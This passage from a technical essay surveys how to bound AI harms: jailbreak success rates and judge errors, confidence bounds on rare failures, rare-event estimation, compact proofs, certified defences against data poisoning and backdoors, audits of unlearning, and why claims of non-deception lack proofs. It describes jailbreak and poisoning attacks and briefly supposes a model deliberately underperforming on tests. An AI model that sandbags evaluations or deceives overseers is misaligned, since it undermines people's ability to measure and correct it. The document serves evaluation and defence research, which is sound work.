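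Requests that are only a few edits apart can also have very different meanings. "How do I kill a process?" is an ordinary question about computers, but replacing its last word with "person" makes it a request for help with murder. A defence that guarantees the same decision for every prompt within one edit must get one of these two wrong. A better specification would cover all requests with the same meaning, but there is no exact test for whether two requests mean the same thing.

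### Attack success rates as lower bounds

The lower bound on H comes from jailbreaks that work. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges.

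One attack, which translates requests into less common languages, had a success rate of 96.0% according to a judge that looks for typical refusal phrases, but only 2.7% according to a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Because such responses contain no refusal but don't help anyone do harm, the 96.0% is not a lower bound on the rate of harmful help.

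The number of tries matters as much as the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 tries. In the phone number example, where p(x) is between 5% and 30%, someone who asks ten times gets the number with a probability between 40% and 97%. Even when BEAVER certifies a prompt as safe, with p(x) at most 10%, as many as 65% of people who ask ten times may get a harmful response. A bound on harm therefore has to specify how many tries the attacker gets.

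Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one try per request, none of the judges counted any successes. With 100 tries per request, the judge that looks for refusals counted a success for every request, and the language model judge counted one for half of them.

Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes, because a judge that rates 100 responses to a request has 100 chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses, independently of one another, it would report a success for half of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Such false alarms can make a lower bound invalid, whereas too few tries only make it loose. Fixing this takes fairly little work, since an expert only has to confirm one harmful response per request.

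Comparisons between attacks or models are just as sensitive to the test setup. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request led another attack by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of responses each attack could use and simplified the rewriting attack's search. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking depends on how testers measure success.

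## Rare failures and average performance

Upper bounds for jailbreaks are hard to get because an attacker can type anything. Developers also want to know how often a model fails on the inputs it normally receives, which is an easier question. For a fixed probability distribution D over inputs, the harm quantity is the average failure rate,

p = Pr[the model fails on a random input from D].

The Clopper-Pearson interval bounds the failure probability p from both sides at a stated confidence. If a chatbot has no failures on the 520 requests in AdvBench, the upper limit on p is 0.57%. That still allows 5,700 harmful answers a day if the chatbot receives a million such requests daily. To show that p is below one in a billion, testers would need three billion trials without a failure.

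### How far a clean test shifts belief

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and we don't know which. The probability that a run of 520 prompts has no failures is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely should lower their probability for the higher one from 50% to 44%.

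In general, n clean trials multiply the odds of a rate p, compared with half that rate, by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

| Higher rate | Probability of 520 clean trials at that rate | Its odds are divided by | Trials needed to divide them by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.30 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

AdvBench is therefore large enough to detect failures that happen once in a hundred prompts, but almost useless for those that happen once in ten thousand. The choice of alternative has a limited effect. Even if we compare a failure rate of 0.1% with a model that never fails, 520 clean trials divide the odds of the 0.1% rate by only 1.7.

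Kaur calls the largest possible shift in the odds within a given testing budget the evidential ceiling. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%. The required shift depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs to divide those odds by 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

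The paper also concludes that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the higher rate is above about 0.13%. We would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. This doesn't imply that a clean test can cancel out a failure somebody has found.

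### Independent trials and realistic inputs

The calculation assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

Testers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur discusses the published evaluation of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that was worse than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

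An expert who adapts each prompt to the model's last answer has run only one trial, however many prompts it took, but that trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds that much would take 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of a 0.1% failure rate with a 0.05% rate. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. Testers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. They will overestimate the strength of the evidence from a failed campaign if the model under test deliberately underperforms.

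The other assumption is that the test inputs resemble those in real use. If they don't, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use, because the model may fail on inputs that are common in use but rare in the test. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks against 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real questions. This doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers' prompts, since most of the real questions came from ordinary users.

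A weaker bound requires only that no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most k times the rate in the test. With k = 10, the limit of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. It is hard to justify any particular k for users whose requests nobody has seen yet.

### Estimating what testers can't sample

For much rarer failures, researchers have tried to estimate p without waiting for failures to occur by chance. At the Alignment Research Center, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, which always chose the most probable next token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and a "failure" meant that the model chose one particular token. They ran each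 model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed only about 65,000 runs.

A tester can use importance sampling, which means drawing inputs from an altered distribution that makes failures common, then correcting for the change. If an input has probability p(x) under D and q(x) under the altered distribution, each failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The estimated failure rate is right on average as long as the altered distribution can produce every failing input.

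An estimate that is right on average may still be far off in most tests. Suppose a model fails on two inputs, A with a probability of 1 in a million and B with a probability of 10 in a million, so the failure rate is 11 in a million. The tester has found only A, and the altered distribution gives A a probability of 10% and B a probability of 1 in a million. In a test of 1,000 samples, about 100 are A, and each counts as 0.00001 failures. B never appears in about 999 of every 1,000 such tests, and the estimate is then about 1 in a million, one-eleventh of the true rate. In the remaining test, B counts as ten failures and the estimate jumps to about 1%.

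The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding any failures. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and extrapolates from them. In quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton split the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. They combine each input's first part with every input's second part, which turns 65,000 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

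Wu and Hilton report average squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which convert into the typical factor by which an estimate is too high or too low:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target token's lead | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each token altered separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
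| Importance sampling, random walk through whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating a rare failure wouldn't have those true probabilities.

### Two methods from 2026

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) corrected an error in the QLD program and tested the methods on the same models without that adjustment. Importance sampling then did worse than QLD because so many of its estimates were zero.

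They also present their own method, GA-AMLS, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's output. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy by many small random steps that never take it below that round's cutoff score. The steps follow a distribution fitted to normal activations. The method repeats this until the target token is the model's output, then multiplies the shares that survived each round to estimate the event's probability. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4^23 is about 0.7 in a billion.

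QLD's estimates are mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are generally closer to the truth but more scattered, and some are far too low. Across tokens, the standard deviation of the error was 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD, depending on the model and the inputs. At the top of these ranges, one standard deviation is a factor of more than 1,000 for GA-AMLS and about 60 for QLD. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, GA-AMLS did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. If underestimates are much worse, as they may be for catastrophic failures, QLD did better on all three.

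Repeating a run doesn't reveal these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran each method five times on the same tokens, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error. The large underestimates came mostly from the fitted distribution, which is the same in every run, so a user could easily mistake five nearly identical estimates for accurate ones.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, consider one fixed prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure. This is the quantity that BEAVER bounds for short responses. They use importance sampling, with an altered copy of the model as the source of samples:

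1. Draw 128 responses from the copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Adjust the copy's weights to raise a score that rewards progress towards the failure, minus a penalty for moving away from the original's probabilities at each token.
3. Strengthen the penalty if a few responses dominate the corrected average, and weaken it if none do.
4. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw new responses from the copy and correct for the difference between the two models.

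The penalty is meant to prevent the problem with input B. A copy that has learned only one way to fail will hardly ever fail in the other ways.

Most of the tests involve estimating how often a model uses a certain rare word when it continues a story. The true probabilities are easy to find because the model computes a probability for every word at each step, even those it doesn't pick. Yang and colleagues tested 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth. For 50-token stories and words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, estimating to within a factor of ten took about 1,100 responses, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even counting the computation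 used to train the copy, the method needed about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. If a response had to contain three given words in any order, the method reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, and for the more common of these events it needed more computation than ordinary sampling. Errors were also larger for Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. For real failures, someone would also have to write a score that covers every important way to fail. If an AI agent can destroy a database either with a delete command or by overwriting the files, a score that rewards only delete commands will probably give an estimate that omits overwriting.

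### Which results are bounds

Of the methods described so far, only ordinary random sampling gives an upper bound on p. Yang and colleagues state that their samples can't certify that the copy covers failures they haven't observed. Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as a way to estimate risk, not as a safety certificate. If either method gives an estimate of one in a billion, the true rate could still be much higher.

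Importance sampling can still give a lower bound. The estimate is never negative and equals p on average, so it is 20 times p or more in at most 5% of cases. Dividing it by 20 gives a lower bound with 95% confidence, even if the altered distribution is poorly chosen. For example, an estimate of one in 100 million from the altered copy gives a lower bound of one in two billion. This argument doesn't apply to the random-walk version, whose correction is also estimated, or to QLD and GA-AMLS, whose estimates can be too high for reasons other than chance.

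### Proofs from a network's inner workings

A proof could give an upper bound on the average failure rate without sampling. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input and count the errors, which is infeasible for large models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a network computes its answers.

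Their networks are tiny transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the true accuracy is easy to check. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information about the numbers. In these networks, the weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so the largest number tends to dominate the average. The network then outputs the number with the most weight.

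This explanation makes it possible to skip most inputs. Take the list 10, 20, 50, 30. The network has to output 50, and the 10 and the 20 can push it toward a wrong answer only through their share of the weighted average. A mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse of them alone. So if the network is right on all lists that end in 30 and contain only 50, 30 and 10, and on all lists that end in 30 and contain only 50, 30 and 20, it must be right on this one too. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with up to three different numbers. It counts a list as an error whenever one of the checks used for that list fails, even if the network gets the list right, so the bound on the error rate is valid but may be loose.

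Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about whatever is left over. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of this last kind, and ran them on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. On average, the results were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 0.08% |
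| Lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 4.7% |
| One of the best shorter proofs | 2 million | 29.8% |
| The same without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 65.1% |

The first figure is the true error rate, so the others are about 60 to 800 times too high. The bounds were fairly stable across seeds, with standard deviations of 0.9 percentage points for the 4.7% bound and 3.3 points for the 29.8% bound. The saving also grows with the length of the list. Lengthening the list from four numbers to ten multiplies the number of inputs by 69 billion but makes the three-number proof only about six times as long.

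The "mean+diff" trick addresses the same weakness that made interval arithmetic loose for x − x². Suppose we need the smallest value of y + (0.1z − y), where y is between 0 and 1 and z is between −1 and 1. If we minimize the two terms separately, we get 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, because y is 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The trick takes the average of the second term over z, which is −y, and moves it into the first term. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.1z, which gives the exact minimum, −0.1.

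Small errors that add up are harder to deal with. The network's attention weights depend on a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product with this pattern causes little error. But multiplying the matrices takes time, so a shorter proof has to approximate each one separately. Gross and colleagues then had to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way, which made the bound on the total error so large that the proof showed nothing. Such errors mostly cancel in practice. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that they don't all have the same sign. Larger networks have many more layers in which the error bound can grow this way.

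The gap is still far too wide for rare failures. Running one of these networks on 100,000 random lists would typically show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is at most about 0.1%, a tighter bound than any of the shorter proofs give. To improve on sampling, a proof would have to bound the error rate well below what testers can measure by sampling. For real language models, it would also need an exact description of the inputs and of what counts as an error.

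### Heuristic arguments instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed giving up certainty. In 2022, Paul Christiano and two colleagues suggested using heuristic arguments, which presume that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason why they aren't. Such an argument would estimate the sum of the hundred errors at about 10. QLD is an early attempt to apply the idea to language models.

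Wu and Hilton illustrate the appeal with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, so importance sampling will almost certainly return zero. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of each code as 1 in 2^256. No one has proved that figure, but few cryptographers would expect it to be far off.

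One way to make such estimates for neural networks is to follow the distribution of the activations from layer to layer without running any samples. Suppose 100 neurons each receive an independent Gaussian input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and apply a ReLU. Each output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. If the next neuron adds the outputs and divides by 10, the result has a mean of 3.99 and the same standard deviation. If we assume the result is also Gaussian, the probability that it exceeds 7 is 0.13 in a million. The true probability is higher, about 1.8 in a million, because the distribution is slightly lopsided. A standard correction for the lopsidedness raises the estimate to 0.6 in a million, and further corrections can bring it closer.

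*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), whose authors include Christiano and Hilton, develops this approach for whole networks. According to Parulekar and Liu, its algorithms can outperform random sampling, including for rare events in which the output crosses a threshold. However, the networks are simple, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Training creates dependencies between neurons that random weights don't have, and a presumption of independence leaves out those dependencies.

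The main objection to heuristic arguments is that the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model fails only when two internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1 in 10,000 inputs. Assuming the features are independent gives a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. If they always occur together, the true rate is 10,000 times higher, and if they never do, it is zero. The estimate also has no confidence level, since the error doesn't come from random sampling and more samples won't remove it. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved for a while, then leveled off and remained less accurate than those from importance sampling.

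Wu and Hilton hope that developers can eventually train models to have a lower estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this means finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Activation extrapolation could in principle also reduce failures that nobody can find. But training against an estimate may teach the model to fail in ways that the estimate misses, much as the filter for DP-SGD lowered the audit results without lowering the proven ε.

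Researchers can check an estimation method on failures that are common enough to sample. This check is of limited use for rarer failures, because QLD's overestimates grow as the target token becomes rarer. A method that is accurate for failures that happen once in 10,000 inputs may be badly wrong for failures that happen once in a billion.

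## Poisoned training data and unlearning

Developers who train on data from the internet can't check every example, so an attacker may be able to insert some of their own. The harm quantity for this poisoning, H(k), is the share of test inputs that an attacker can make the model misclassify by inserting or deleting at most k training examples. The attacker may change nothing, so the ordinary error rate is a lower bound on H(k) for every k. Upper bounds on H(k) resemble those in privacy, because both limit how much a few training examples can affect the result.

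### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each example to a part, so a poisoned example can't move other examples to different parts. The method also fixes the random seeds, so a model changes only if its own part of the data does.

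Suppose 250 models vote 180 for "cat" and 40 for "dog", with the other 30 votes spread over other classes. Inserting or deleting one example affects one part, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, it switches a vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 140 by 2. After 70 such changes, the vote is 110 to 110. Ties go to the class with the lower number in a fixed list, so the answer survives 70 changes if "cat" has the lower number and 69 if "dog" does. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can affect two parts, so the answer survives only 35 or 34 replacements, respectively.

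A lead of 140 votes is unusual for CIFAR-10. With 250 models, each learns from about 200 images and is right 35% of the time, so the right class gets 88 votes on average. The table lists the largest number of changes for which the proof still covers half of the test images, which makes the upper bound on H(k) 50%. The lower bound is the error rate without poisoning.

| Data | Attacker changes | Models | k | H(k) lies between |
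|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Whole examples | 50 | 9 | 29.84% and 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole examples | 250 | 5 | 44.35% and 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 25 | 9.11% and 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 10.98% and 50% |
| MNIST | Whole examples | 1,200 | 448 | 4.15% and 50% |

Using more models allows a larger lead in the vote but leaves less training data for each model. With 50 models, even a unanimous vote tolerates only 25 changes, so the upper bound reaches 100% at 26 changes, about 0.05% of the training images. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 44.52%. The defence works much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then use features learned from all the images.

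Under H(k), the attacker can change different training examples for each test image. H(k) is therefore appropriate for modeling an attacker who wants one particular image misclassified, but it overstates the damage a single poisoned dataset can do to the whole test set.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning a task takes at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, a vote among models that learn as efficiently as possible is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and a constant factor can be large.

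### An upper bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a change to the training data can alter the probability of any training outcome, including the outcome that the model misclassifies a particular image. Suppose a training procedure produces a model that classifies the image correctly with probability p. After k insertions or deletions of training examples, ignoring δ, the probability of a wrong answer is at most e^(kε) · (1 − p). If this bound is below one half, the right answer is still the most common one over many training runs.

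With p = 95% and ε = 0.93, this certifies two changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) certifies more by using the whole curve of ε and δ instead of one pair. For Gaussian noise, one change moves the two bell curves μ standard deviations apart and k changes move them kμ apart, so the answer stays the same as long as k is below Φ⁻¹(p)/μ. An ε of 0.93 with δ = 0.00001 corresponds to μ = 0.25. The limit is then 1.645/0.25 = 6.6, which certifies six changes.

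At ε = 8, μ is 1.67, so an answer needs a probability p above 95.2% to be certified against even one change to the training data. A privacy guarantee that greatly reduces accuracy may therefore give almost no protection against poisoning. The certificate applies to the most common answer over many training runs, so estimating p requires training many models.

Saxena and colleagues point out that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD did not account for the gradient sum shifting further as the number of poisoned examples grows. If k of them land in one batch, the sum can move by kC, not just C. The certificate may therefore have overstated robustness to poisoning.

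They also show that the partition vote is a form of differential privacy. If we pick one of the 250 models at random and publish its answer, k changes to the training data affect that answer with probability at most k/250. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = k/250, and the same reasoning as above gives the limit of about 70 changes for a vote of 180 to 40. It would be worthless as a privacy guarantee, because δ for one record is 0.004, which is 200 times 1/n, where n is the number of training records in CIFAR-10.

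### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, later produces the wrong answer. Developers can't rely on finding backdoors after training, since some provably can't be detected by any efficient test. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the partition vote also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already cause errors in models trained on clean data.

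Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, avoid this condition by limiting the size of the trigger. Their threat model sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and on the changes to each image, its label and the test image. The defence draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to the sample and the test image, trains a model and records its answer. It repeats this 1,000 times for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 times for MNIST, then returns the most common answer.

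An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest one to interpret is total variation, the most by which the probability of any event can differ between them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, each by a change of length at most 0.25, and the trigger has the same maximum length. The defence draws 100 images with replacement and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If s of the drawn images are poisoned, the total change is at most 0.25 · √(s + 1), or half of √(s + 1) standard deviations. The total variation is then at most

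2Φ(√(s + 1)/4) − 1.

This is 20% for s = 0, 28% for s = 1 and 34% for s = 2. The average over all values of s is 27%, so the attacker can lower the right answer's probability by at most 27 percentage points and raise another answer's probability by at most the same amount. The right answer stays ahead if its lead is above 54 points. Without the random sampling, all 100 poisoned images would be included, the total variation could reach 99%, and hardly any lead would be enough.

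Rose and Oprea tested this on a set of handwritten ones and sevens, limiting both the poisoned changes and the trigger to a length of 1. An earlier defence, RAB, which adds noise but uses all the data, certified nothing useful once attackers could poison more than 0.5% of the images. The new defence still certified an accuracy of over 45% with 2% poisoned, so H is at most 55%. But a program that always answers "one" can't be poisoned and would be right about half of the time on this task.

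In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in an earlier certificate for graphs, such as a set of papers linked by citations. A network that ignored the links, and so couldn't be harmed by false ones, had higher certified accuracy on every dataset.

### Attacks on the same defences

Gosch and colleagues also attacked their own version of the partition vote. They designed false links to mislead a single network, then gave the same links to an ensemble of 800 networks. The ensemble's accuracy hardly changed, so the attack gave a lower bound barely above the ordinary error rate. This is only weak evidence that the upper bound is loose, because the attack wasn't designed for an ensemble. A better attack would have to account for how the defence divides the links and for the training of hundreds of networks.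 Gosch and colleagues call designing one an open problem.

For flipped labels, the gap between attack and proof can almost disappear. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that extremely wide neural networks behave like much simpler models. In one such model with two classes, each training example adds a fixed amount to a total or subtracts it, depending on the example's label, and the sign of the total determines the predicted class. Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 9. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 1, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −5, which changes the prediction. No single flip can do this, because one flip lowers the total by at most 8. The calculation therefore gives both an attack that works and a proof that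 no smaller one does.

With more than two classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the number of flips an ensemble can tolerate, and the two largely coincide. In one test on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of ten models, half of the correctly classified images tolerated at least 219 flips. Counting votes can certify at most five flips with ten models, because it assumes that one flip can change a model's answer. With 1,000 models, half of the correctly classified images tolerated at least 173 flips, whether certified by counting votes or by looking inside the models. Counting votes therefore gives a very loose bound for a few robust models but a nearly exact one for many fragile models.

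These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they assume that the attacker does not alter the images. For poisoned images, the intervals in the table above are a better guide. They are about 6 to 46 percentage points wide, and no attack was used to set their lower ends.

### Certified unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular training examples, such as a person's photographs, from a model. Retraining without those examples works but takes a lot of compute. The partition vote needs less, since removing one example requires retraining only one of the 250 models, and the result is exactly the ensemble that would have existed without the example. The drawback is again that models trained on small parts of the data are less accurate.

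Other methods modify the finished model and aim for a result that is only approximately the same. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a model from a reference algorithm that never receives the removed examples. Both are random, because training is. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every choice of examples to remove and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ and Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

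A model trained with differential privacy meets this condition for one example without any unlearning. But the people who ask for removal may have thousands of examples in the data, and the privacy guarantee weakens with each additional example.

Most proofs of certified unlearning require a convex loss, according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). If the loss also has a single minimum, developers can estimate how far removing some examples moves it, shift the parameters accordingly, and add enough noise to hide the remaining error. A few recent methods work for neural networks. Model clipping keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of zero while adding noise at many steps, then trains on the remaining data. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier version of the model, trains it without the removed examples, and adds noise at the end. Its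 proof covers only training that uses all the data at every step.

### Audits of unlearning

Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted the privacy audit that uses many canaries at once to test unlearning. They train on a random half of a pool of candidate batches, apply the unlearning algorithm to that half, and guess from the resulting model which batches were in the training data. If unlearning works, the guesses should be little better than chance. Two unlearned models may each differ from the reference by ε, and therefore from each other by 2ε, so the auditors halve the bound they get.

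For three methods without a valid proof for neural networks, the lower bounds on ε were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images removed | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes removed | Shakespeare's plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Training to do worse on the removed data | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

Values of 80 or more mean the models had hardly any protection. The simpler check of comparing accuracy on removed and new images would not have revealed this. After either of the first two methods, the network classified about 59% of the randomly removed images correctly and 53% or 54% of new ones, a difference that might look like nearly complete forgetting.

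The Hessian-based method has a proof, but only for convex losses, so the 142.5 result doesn't contradict it. The result shows what can happen when developers rely on a certificate whose conditions don't hold. The method also reduced accuracy on the remaining images to 69%, compared with 92% or 93% for the other two methods.

For model clipping, the lower bound was about 0, even in tests where the proven ε was 100,000. An upper bound that high gives no meaningful guarantee, but with six batches and 100 test runs, even perfect guesses would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2. The two bounds also rest on different assumptions about δ. The audit assumes δ = 0, but methods that add Gaussian noise have a finite ε only when δ is above zero.

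The gap is narrower for simple convex problems, where Sarmasarkar and colleagues could use the same δ as the proof. In one problem, the proven upper bounds were 1, 5 and 10, and the lower bounds were 0.39, 1.45 and 2.50. In another, the upper bound was 50 and the lower bound was only 1.47. The best privacy audits come much closer to the proven upper bound.

### Why language models usually have only attack evidence

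The known proofs don't fit the way developers train large language models, because the loss isn't convex and the noise that a proof requires could ruin a model with billions of parameters. Good audits of these models are also infeasible. The six-batch audit of model clipping took 1,000 runs of training and unlearning to learn what each of the 20 possible combinations looks like, and another 100 to test the guesses, which is practical for a small image classifier. According to *SMI* (2026), auditors commonly treat a model retrained without the removed data as the ideal result, but even one such retraining may be too expensive for a large language model.

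Developers also often want to remove knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, rather than a known list of documents. After certified unlearning of ten documents, the model could still repeat a fact that it also learned from a thousand others. To apply the definition, developers would have to find every document that teaches the fact, including those that only imply it.

The remaining way to test unlearning is to try to recover the removed material, for example by rewording questions or briefly training the model on related text. If an attacker recovers a long passage that the model could hardly have produced without the removed documents, unlearning has failed. Even if the attacker recovers nothing, further training might still bring the material back. A certificate, like a privacy guarantee, would also cover that case.

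## Dangerous capabilities and alignment: why the upper bound is missing

Two of the gravest safety claims are that a model can't help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction and that it doesn't deceive the people who use or oversee it. Nobody has proved a useful upper bound on the harm in either case. Differential privacy has such a bound because it meets five conditions at once:

1. There is an exact specification of failure.
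2. Testers can recognize a failure when they find one.
3. A proof can cover the whole set of cases, and that set matches real use.
4. A proof method scales to the system, or the designers add noise that makes the proof easy.
5. Attacks search the same set of cases that the proof covers.

Certificates for image classifiers and certificates against jailbreaks fall short on the third condition, because they cover only some of the ways to attack. Claims about dangerous capabilities and alignment have trouble with all five:

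| Condition | Privacy of DP-SGD | "Cannot help build a weapon" | "Does not deceive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | The inequality that defines ε | Depends on the weapon, the user and what counts as help | Depends on what the model believes and intends |
| Recognizable failures | The auditor knows which canaries were in the data | Experts can judge the advice, but a full test means building the weapon | Testers can check whether a statement is false, but not whether it is a lie |
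| Set of cases | All neighbouring datasets | All prompts, tools and further training | All situations, including those where nobody is watching |
| Proof method | Clipping and added noise | None | None |
| Attacks on the same set | Audits that insert gradients | Evaluators try a small part of the set | Testers can try only situations that they can stage |

For the weapon claim, we can at least write the harm quantity down. Let s(a) be the probability that someone succeeds when they use the model in way a, and s₀ the probability that they succeed without it. Then

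H = sup { s(a) − s₀ : a in A },

where A contains every prompt, every tool the person could connect to the model and, if they have its weights, every kind of further training. Nobody can measure s(a) or s₀ directly, so evaluators use harmless substitute tasks.

Deception is harder to define. A model's false claim that a dangerous drug is safe may be a mistake or a lie, and the text is the same either way.

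Developers can meet the first two conditions by narrowing the claim, as in BEAVER's test for leaked email addresses, but the narrower claim leaves out most of what people fear.

### What capability evaluations can bound

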